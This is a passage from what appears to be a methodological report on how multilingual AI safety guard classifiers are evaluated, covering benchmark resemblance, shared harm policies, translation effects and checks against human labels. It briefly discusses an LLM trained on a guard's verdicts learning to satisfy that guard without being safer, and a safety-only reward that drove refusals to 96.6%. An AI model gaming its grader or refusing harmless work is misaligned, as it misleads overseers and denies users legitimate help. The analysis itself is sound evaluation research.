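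Qwen's results allow a rough check, because the same tests exist in English. PolyGuard was trained on Chinese translations from a different translator, TowerInstruct. If familiarity with Qwen-MT helped, Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard should be larger in Chinese than in English. The table shows that lead in F1 points for the largest Qwen3Guard model. For each test, it uses the better of the model's two settings, as Qwen does in its averages.

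| Test | Lead in English | Lead in Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 11.3 | 9.0 | −2.3 |
| WildGuardMix test set, prompts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails, replies | 7.1 | 8.0 | +0.9 |
| WildGuardMix test set, replies | 1.0 | 7.5 | +6.5 |
| XSTest, replies | 30.3 | 39.1 | +8.8 |

The lead grew for replies but not for prompts, although a familiar translator should have helped with both. The quality of PolyGuard's training data is a better explanation. GPT-4o rated TowerInstruct's translations of replies much lower than its translations of prompts, so PolyGuard may have learned to judge Chinese replies less well.

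The table shows another effect of a shared source. In English, PolyGuard scores within a point of Qwen3Guard on the WildGuardMix test set, the original of PolyGuardPrompts, but trails it by at least seven points on the other tests.

### The same harm policy

Kumar and colleagues' test suite can be used to isolate the effect of the labeling policy, because GPT-4o labeled its XSafety prompts under both Llama Guard 3's policy and the Aegis policy. On the English prompts, Aegis-Defensive led Llama Guard 3 by 5.8 points under Llama Guard 3's policy and by 12.0 under the Aegis policy. The prompts, the labeler and both guards stayed the same, so the six-point change came from the policy. On the translated XSafety prompts and on MultiJail, switching the policy changed the gap by less than half a point, so the benefit of sharing a policy with the labeler varied across these test sets.

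Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label also shows how much policy alone can change a score. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe rather than safe lowers the largest version's F1 on OpenAI's moderation test from 81.3 to 68.8 and raises it on the Aegis test from 76.0 to 91.4. Qwen chooses the better setting for each test, which partly fits the guard to that test's policy, and this option wasn't available for the other guards in the comparison.

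Qwen developed both Qwen3Guard and an in-house test of politically sensitive Chinese text, and both follow the same policy. On the test's prompts, Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 88.6, PolyGuard 48.3 and Llama Guard 3 19.8. A rule that flagged every prompt would get 75.8, because 61% of them are harmful. Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by an average of 16.7 points across the three Chinese prompt tests, but by 4.9 when the in-house test is excluded.

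### What happens to guards on unfamiliar prompts

The broadest comparison of guards on public and new prompts covers only English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results do not prove this.

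The new prompts were also harder, which is probably a large part of the explanation. Young wrote them to hide bad intentions behind professional language. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access a company's database. Another prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question that would be safe under many harm policies. The mix of labels changed too. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything was bound to do worse on the new set.

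Changes in the guards' ranking are more informative than the overall drop in scores, because every guard got the same harder prompts. Qwen3Guard was 3.9 points ahead of WildGuard on the public prompts and 7.7 points behind on the new ones. This is consistent with Qwen3Guard's training data resembling the public prompts more closely, but 7.7 points is only 11 prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 dropped the least, but it had little room to fall because it scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

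The 2026 paper *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* describes a more controlled change. It reports that prompt classifiers with 400 million parameters lost 8 to 23 percentage points of accuracy when the prompts were in capital letters. Capitals don't change a request's meaning, so harder content cannot explain the loss. Accuracy on text like the training data did not reveal this weakness.

### PolyGuard and CultureGuard on each other's tests

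*CultureGuard* reports each guard's scores on both guards' benchmarks, so readers can estimate how much a guard gains when the benchmark resembles its training data. The table uses the version of CultureGuard with cultural adaptation but without the later additions.

| Task | Guard | PolyGuardPrompts | CultureGuard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-Qwen | 84.68 | 84.94 |
| Prompts | CultureGuard | 78.88 | 85.58 |
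| Prompts | PolyGuard's lead | +5.80 | −0.64 |
| Replies | PolyGuard-Qwen | 74.19 | 80.41 |
| Replies | CultureGuard | 70.82 | 85.56 |
| Replies | PolyGuard's lead | +3.37 | −5.15 |

Each guard scores higher than the other on its own benchmark. Switching benchmarks changes PolyGuard's lead by 6.44 points for prompts and 8.52 for replies. The pattern holds for all four versions of CultureGuard, with shifts of 5.6 to 9.7 points for prompts and 4.9 to 8.5 for replies. Either benchmark alone is a weak basis for choosing between the guards, because the gap between their scores is smaller than the shift from switching benchmarks.

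A simple model shows what the shift measures. Let s be PolyGuard's lead on a neutral test, a its advantage on its own benchmark, and b CultureGuard's advantage on its own. Then:

- PolyGuard's lead on PolyGuardPrompts is s + a.
- PolyGuard's lead on CultureGuard's test is s − b.
- The difference between the two leads is a + b.

The shift of 6.44 points is therefore the sum of two advantages, and separating them requires an estimate of s. The CultureGuard paper also compares both guards on four outside tests of prompts (RTP-LX, MultiJail, XSafety and Aya Red-teaming), where PolyGuard trailed by an average of only 0.19 points. If s is −0.19, PolyGuard's advantage on its own benchmark is about 6.0 points and CultureGuard's is about 0.4.

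This split is rough. The outside tests consist mostly of harmful prompts, so they barely measure false alarms. With the final version of CultureGuard, the same calculation gives PolyGuard a home advantage of about 8 points and CultureGuard a negative one, which makes little sense. PolyGuard's advantage is larger in both cases, but its exact size is uncertain.

#### Why the shift does not measure translation

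The two benchmarks differ in their English sources, harm categories and labels, and each guard was trained on data that matched its own benchmark in all three.

A shared translator is a poor explanation for the shift. Google Translate produced both the training and test data for CultureGuard, while different systems translated PolyGuard's training data and PolyGuardPrompts. If a familiar translator were the main advantage, CultureGuard should have gained more on its own prompt test than PolyGuard did, but it seems to have gained less.

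Similar shifts occur without translation. In Qwen's English results, WildGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by 12.5 points on prompts from the WildGuardMix test set, which comes from the same source as WildGuard's training data, but trails it by 7.4 points on OpenAI's moderation test. Both tests were originally written in English, and differences in source and policy are enough to explain the shift of almost 20 points.

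A test that resembles the training data can also distort comparisons of native and translated data. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared native and translated instructions for training general-purpose LLMs, using eight models and nine benchmarks. It found that the conclusion can reverse depending on which training and test sets are combined. PolyGuard's 20-point gap between translated data and chat logs also depends on the test set, since it appears on PolyGuardPrompts but not on outside tests.

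### When the benchmark and the grader omit the same harms

A guard's published accuracy may not hold on other text. Using that guard to grade LLMs on a translated benchmark creates a different problem. If neither the benchmark nor the guard's training data includes local harms, the guard never has to judge any. Human reviewers who check a sample of its verdicts will agree with most of them, because the sample has no local harms either.

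Suppose a guard has a recall of 0.85 on the kinds of harm found in translated data and 0.50 on local harms. These numbers are invented. If local harms make up 30% of the harmful replies that users get, the guard's overall recall is:

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.745

A translated benchmark would still put its recall at 0.85.

The effect on an LLM's safety score can be larger. Suppose an LLM gives harmful replies to 20% of translated prompts and 40% of prompts about local harms, and 30% of real harmful requests concern local harms. Its true rate of harmful replies is then 26%. The next table shows the rate researchers would report with different prompts and graders, ignoring false alarms.

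| Prompts | Graded by this guard | Graded perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| 70% translated, 30% local | 17.9% | 26.0% |

Adding local prompts while keeping the same guard raises the reported rate by less than one point, so the researchers could easily conclude that local harms make little difference. A perfect grader used only on translated prompts would also miss the problem. Finding it requires both local prompts and a grader that recognizes local harm.

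The omission can also change which LLM looks safer. Suppose a second LLM gives harmful replies to 22% of translated prompts but only 10% of local ones, for a true rate of 18.4%. On the translated benchmark, this guard would measure a rate of 18.7% for the second LLM and 17.0% for the first, so the less safe LLM would look safer. Adding local prompts corrects the order in this example, even with the same guard, giving 14.6% for the second LLM and 17.9% for the first. A flawed grader can sometimes rank LLMs correctly while understating the harm from all of them.

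In practice, the size of the omission depends on the type of harm. Guards did well on the Southeast Asian prompts about local topics when the harm was obvious, so a recall as low as 0.50 is more plausible for taboos than for ordinary scams with local names.

Agreement between benchmarks does not rule out the problem. In Thellmann and colleagues' study of knowledge tests, 29 models ranked similarly on translated MMLU and Denmark's citizenship test, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means an identical order). But once the researchers controlled for model size and language proficiency, the translated score explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in the Danish results. Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so rankings can agree even when one test measures little of the local knowledge that the other covers. Two safety benchmarks could agree for the same reason.

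### When a guard helps choose its own test

Resemblance also arises when one guard helps check another's data. PolyGuard was part of the four-model jury that checked CultureGuard's adapted examples, alongside an older NVIDIA guard and two general-purpose LLMs. The jury could not change labels, but its votes decided which adapted examples stayed in the training and test data.

This kind of selection favors the jury members. Suppose each of the four independently agrees with the original labels 80% of the time, and the researchers keep an example if at least three agree with its label. They would keep 82% of the examples, and each member would agree with 87.5% of the labels on those. A guard outside the jury that also agreed with 80% of the original labels, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the jury's, would still agree with 80%, so the jury members would score 7.5 points higher without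 being more accurate.

PolyGuard's real gain on CultureGuard's test must be smaller than in this example, because only some items needed cultural adaptation and the jury read them in English before translation. The gain could still be one reason PolyGuard nearly matches CultureGuard on CultureGuard's own prompts.

The same four models had more influence over CultureGuard's jailbreak test, because their votes produced its labels. PolyGuard, one of the four, scored 89.0 on the prompts and 89.9 on the replies, higher than any other guard outside the CultureGuard family. But voting on the labels did not guarantee a high score. The older NVIDIA guard, which also voted but was trained for English, scored only 66.7 on the prompts, lower than Llama Guard 3, which did not vote.

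The jury's mistakes can also enter CultureGuard's training data. If adapting a harmless joke for Thailand makes it offensive and most of the jury misses this, the joke stays in the data with its "safe" label, and CultureGuard is trained to classify similar jokes as safe. Because Llama Guard 3 helped label PolyGuard's training data, a mistake could in principle pass from Llama Guard 3 to PolyGuard and then to CultureGuard.

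#### Related graders

Research on LLM judges suggests that scores can also depend on whether the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges comparing answers from LLMs trained on synthetic data, and found that they tended to favor an LLM if its data came from a related model. The paper's measure of this bias averaged 19.3% when the data came from a model derived from the judge and the training instructions were the same, 8.9% for models in the same series, and 2.8% for models from different series. These judges were choosing the better answer, not detecting harm, so the figures may not apply to guards.

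A more direct version of this problem arises when a guard grades an LLM that was trained on the guard's own verdicts, because the LLM can learn to satisfy the guard without becoming equally safe by other standards. Qwen used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward in training an LLM to be safer, so as a precaution it graded the result with WildGuard and a large Qwen3 model instead of Qwen3Guard.

| LLM, answering without written-out reasoning | Safe replies according to WildGuard | Safe replies according to the Qwen3 model |
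|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| After training for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% |

Both graders' scores showed a large improvement, which makes it unlikely that the LLM had only learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. Their final safety scores differed by almost 12 points. The Qwen3 model was the less independent grader, because a version of it had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, but it was also the stricter one.

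### When resemblance is an advantage

A grader that closely matches a benchmark can also be the right choice, because its job is to apply that benchmark's harm policy. On CultureGuard's test, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 77.6 on prompts and 78.5 on replies without any guard training. After NVIDIA trained it on the matching data, it scored 85.2 and 85.5, slightly better than the 84.6 and 83.6 of Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model about 50 times as large.

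NVIDIA's researchers note that a general-purpose model may define "unsafe" differently from the guidelines behind their labels. The smaller trained guard is therefore cheaper and more accurate for measuring how often LLMs violate NVIDIA's policy on NVIDIA's prompts. Choosing an unrelated guard for its independence could make the measurement less accurate, because that guard would apply a different policy.

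NVIDIA used its guard to grade LLMs' replies to the harmful prompts in CultureGuard's test. The small model Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano gave safe replies to 97.1% of the English prompts but only 67.3% of those in other languages. Gemma 2 27B gave safe replies to 96.7% and 95.5%, respectively. Nemotron Nano's gap of almost 30 points is hard to attribute to grading errors alone, especially since the guard was trained on all the languages in the test.

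The results support a claim about these prompts and this policy, but the researchers go further and call the Gemma 2 models the safest "when it comes to multilingual safety." They acknowledge that their fixed list of harm categories may miss culture-specific harms. If Gemma 2 often gave harmful answers about a Thai taboo outside those categories, neither the prompts nor the grader would be likely to show it.

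## How can an evaluator check whether a grader's training data undermines a result?

An evaluator can trace where the prompts, the responses and the grader's training data came from, then work out which conclusions would still hold if the grader made plausible errors. This takes little work, but it shows only where errors are likely. Speakers of each language have to label a sample of the responses to find out how many errors the grader made.

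*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, February 2026) is a good test case because its only safety grader was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, and it reports no human check of that guard's verdicts. The paper's method aims to make LLMs safer in languages with little safety training. It finds neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then changes a small set of weights so that a harmful prompt in Bengali, for example, produces activity more like what its English equivalent produces. Liang, Wang and Wang tested seven small Llama and Qwen models on 313 harmful prompts in eight languages.

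The table shows how many of the 313 responses the guard flagged before and after the edit, for three of the models.

| Language | Named in Qwen3Guard's training breakdown? | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 6 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | Yes | 61 → 27 | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 |
| Japanese | Yes | 149 → 81 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Thai | Yes | 69 → 30 | 22 → 4 | 27 → 12 |
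| Indonesian | Yes | 104 → 38 | 19 → 5 | 21 → 6 |
| Vietnamese | No | 31 → 4 | 10 → 2 | 21 → 6 |
| Bengali | No | 179 → 144 | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | No | 109 → 115 | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

### Step 1: Trace the prompts

The prompts come from StrongREJECT, an English benchmark from 2024. Liang and colleagues do not say who wrote them, so an evaluator would have to look that up in the original StrongREJECT paper. Hunyuan-MT-7B, a translation model from Tencent, produced the other seven versions, and the study reports no check of their quality.

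The study treats every translated prompt as harmful, which is a form of label propagation. If a mistranslation made a request harmless, a helpful answer would be safe, and the guard would be right not to flag it. Poor Bengali translations could therefore make a model look safer in Bengali than it is.

Hunyuan-MT-7B translated both the test prompts and the examples that the researchers used to compute the edit. They call the test "strict zero-shot" because none of its prompts appeared among those examples, but the edit may still work partly because it fits Hunyuan's phrasing. An evaluator could check this with prompts written by native speakers, but not with a better grader.

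### Step 2: Trace the grader

Qwen3Guard's training breakdown lists five of the eight languages. The other three, Vietnamese, Bengali and Hebrew, may be among the "others", which make up about 5% of the data, so the guard may have been trained on some examples in them. Its translated examples came from Qwen-MT, so it should not be especially tuned to Hunyuan's phrasing.

Qwen used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B to generate harmful responses for the guard's training data, and five of the seven models in the study are from the Qwen2 or Qwen2.5 series. If the guard detects harmful text from Qwen models more easily than from Llama models, the Llama models would look safer by comparison.

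The evaluator also needs to know what counted as a failure. Liang and colleagues counted responses that the guard flagged as "unsafe", but do not say what they did with "controversial" ones. When Abdelnasser and colleagues used the same guard to grade Karnak, an Arabic LLM, counting controversial responses as failures raised Karnak's failure rate from 9.1% to 19.8%.

A guard can grade responses badly even in a language it was trained on. PolyGuard's training data includes Arabic, and in Qwen's evaluation it had an F1 of 77.2 on the Arabic responses in its own benchmark. But when Abdelnasser and colleagues tested it on 1,440 responses from Arabic LLMs, it caught only 6.7% of the harmful ones, which works out to an F1 of about 12.

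### Step 3: Separate the prompts from the responses

The prompts in this study are translations, but the model under test wrote each response itself. A guard that misjudges translated text would therefore not necessarily misjudge the responses.

The responses may not be in the same language as the prompts. Abdelnasser and colleagues took five sixths of their sample from prompts in regional Arabic dialects, yet 98.5% of the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. Their results therefore show very little about how well guards grade responses in dialect. Liang and colleagues do not report the language of the responses. If a Llama model answered many Bengali prompts in English, the Bengali score would partly measure the guard's performance on English. Running a language identification tool on the saved responses would show whether this happened.

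Small models also produce nonsense in languages they handle poorly. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had two LLMs grade responses from Llama 3 8B, with "invalid" as a third option. GPT-4o labeled 94 of 311 Swahili responses invalid, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 71 of 315 invalid. Neither gave that label to any English response. Qwen3Guard has no "invalid" label, so it must classify nonsense as safe, controversial or unsafe.

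Separating invalid responses from unsafe ones can change the meaning of a result. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swahili failure rate of 63.81% for one of its safety-trained models. Invalid responses account for 57.14 percentage points of that and unsafe ones for 6.67, so the model was mostly failing to write usable Swahili.

### Step 4: Decide which conclusions survive

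Let p be the true share of harmful responses, r the guard's recall, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then:

rp + f(1 − p)

If r and f stay the same before and after the edit, the measured change is:

(r − f) × (p before − p after)

As long as the guard flags harmful responses more often than safe ones, grading errors shrink the measured change but do not reverse it. For Qwen2.5-7B in Bengali, the flagged share fell by 12.1 points. To use invented error rates as an example, if the guard flagged 85% of harmful responses and 10% of safe ones, the share of responses that were actually harmful would have fallen by 16.2 points.

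Comparisons between languages are less reliable because r and f can differ between languages. Before the edit, the guard flagged 31.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's Bengali responses and 5.1% of its English ones. If the true rate were about 5% in both languages, the guard would have to be wrongly flagging about 28% of safe Bengali responses. That would be a very high error rate, so Qwen is probably less safe in Bengali, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference between Vietnamese and English is only five responses, which a small difference in grading could erase.

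The Hebrew results weaken the paper's claim that the edit "consistently reduces harmful completions" across languages. The number of harmful completions rose by six for one Llama model and seven for the other. These increases could be due to chance. To check this, the evaluator would need to know how many prompts switched in each direction.

All of this assumes that the edit did not alter the style of the responses. If edited models write vaguer or less coherent text, r and f can change too, and the before-and-after comparison is no longer reliable. In one of the paper's own experiments, a variant of the edit cut Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 18.58% to 0.11%, while the share of responses the guard flagged rose from 28.3% to 68.6%. Either the damaged model wrote far more harmful text, or the guard flagged nonsense as unsafe. Reading a few dozen of the responses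 would probably show which.

The main version of the edit kept math accuracy at 18.36%, so it did not cause a general breakdown. But that figure is an average over languages, so accuracy could still have collapsed in one of them.

### Have speakers label a sample

The most useful check is a small test set in which native speakers write the prompts and speakers of the same language label the responses. The native prompts test whether a result depends on translated wording, and the human labels provide a standard that doesn't come from another model.

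Two studies compared a Qwen guard with human labels in several languages before relying on it, and agreement varied much more by language in one than in the other. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) used responses to 50 harmful prompts per language. The guard matched the human labels on 100% of responses in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that accept images as well as text, used 3,840 responses in ten languages and found agreement between 90.6% and 95.6% in every language.

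The 14% total error rate for Bengali is half the false-alarm rate needed to fully explain the weight-editing study's gap between Bengali and English. But with only 50 responses, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%, and the study does not separate false alarms from missed harm.

The annotators in that study also read Korean translations by GPT-5, so the lower scores could reflect translation errors as well as grading errors. Qin and colleagues' five annotators agreed with GPT-4o on more than 97% of a sample, but they also read machine translations, in this case into English. The researchers acknowledge that this did not validate grading in the original languages. An annotator who reads only the translation cannot catch a threat that the translation removed.

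Zhao and colleagues avoided this by recruiting annotators whose first or primary language matched the text. They sampled 20 responses per language, along with 60 prompts. An evaluator could recruit annotators the same way but should use a larger sample, because a grader that got 16 of 20 responses right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%.

#### What the Arabic check found

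Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label each of the 1,440 Arabic responses, with a third resolving disagreements. The table shows how each guard's verdicts compare with those labels, and what share of two Arabic LLMs' responses each guard flagged on the full benchmark. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe.

| Grader | Accuracy | Recall | Flagged, Karnak 1 | Flagged, ALLaM 2 |
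|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 6.9% | 1.3% |

PolyGuard's accuracy of 59.0% is only slightly better than the 57.6% that would come from calling everything safe. Using PolyGuard alone would have made Karnak appear safer than ALLaM, the reverse of what the other guards indicate. The majority vote did much worse than Qwen3Guard because two guards that missed most of the harm could outvote the one that caught it.

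Qwen3Guard's recall is probably well below 89% on the full benchmark. The researchers drew about half the sample from responses that at least one guard had flagged, to get enough harmful examples. Their figures imply that Qwen3Guard passed 744 of the sampled responses as safe and that 67 of those, or 9%, were harmful. On the full benchmark, it passed about 89% of all responses. If 9% of those were also harmful, it caught only about half of the harmful responses. This estimate is rough, partly because the sample gave each harm category equal weight, but it shows why evaluators should adjust for how they drew the sample.

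### Add a grader with a different lineage

A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Qwen graded its safety-trained LLM with WildGuard and a large Qwen3 model instead of Qwen3Guard. WildGuard meets this condition better because the large Qwen3 model belongs to the same family as both Qwen3Guard and the LLM under test. But the large model was stricter than WildGuard, so its extra flags are still worth investigating.

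Separate safety graders also missed a rise in refusals. When Qwen rewarded the LLM only for safety, the LLM's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, but both graders rated at least 99.7% of its responses safe. An evaluator therefore needs to measure refusals separately, including on harmless prompts. The weight-editing study's safety test had no harmless prompts.

WildGuard, Qwen's choice, would not suit the weight-editing study because its English training makes it a poor grader of Bengali or Hebrew. A general-purpose LLM from another developer would be a better candidate, provided that speakers of those languages have already found it reliable in them.

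Qin and colleagues regraded the same responses with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, an LLM from a different developer. Their main result held, with the average failure rate of Qwen-3-8B on one test falling from 22.1% to 6.5% under GPT-4o, from 17.2% to 4.8% under GPT-5.5, and from 19.6% to 3.9% under GLM-5.2. But some rankings changed. In the Llama 3 experiments, a rival training method called rDPO ranked sixth of 14 under GPT-4o but second under GPT-5.5, ahead of one of the researchers' own two methods.

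An evaluator can also use the speaker-labeled sample to check whether two graders make independent mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of the harmful responses. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 4% of those responses. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure will be close to 20%, and the second grader will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

### Report translated and local items separately

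A combined average can hide a weakness on local harms, especially if most of the test is translated. For each group of prompts, evaluators should report how often the LLM gave harmful responses and how often the grader agreed with speakers. Otherwise, a low failure rate on local prompts could mean that the LLM was safe or that the grader missed the harm.

Comparing translated prompts with native ones about local subjects would change both wording and content. For the weight-editing study, Bengali speakers could write one set of prompts about the same harms as StrongREJECT and another about harms specific to Bangladesh or West Bengal. If the edit worked on the translations but on neither new set, it probably depended on Hunyuan's phrasing. If it failed only on the local set, the cause was more likely unfamiliar content.
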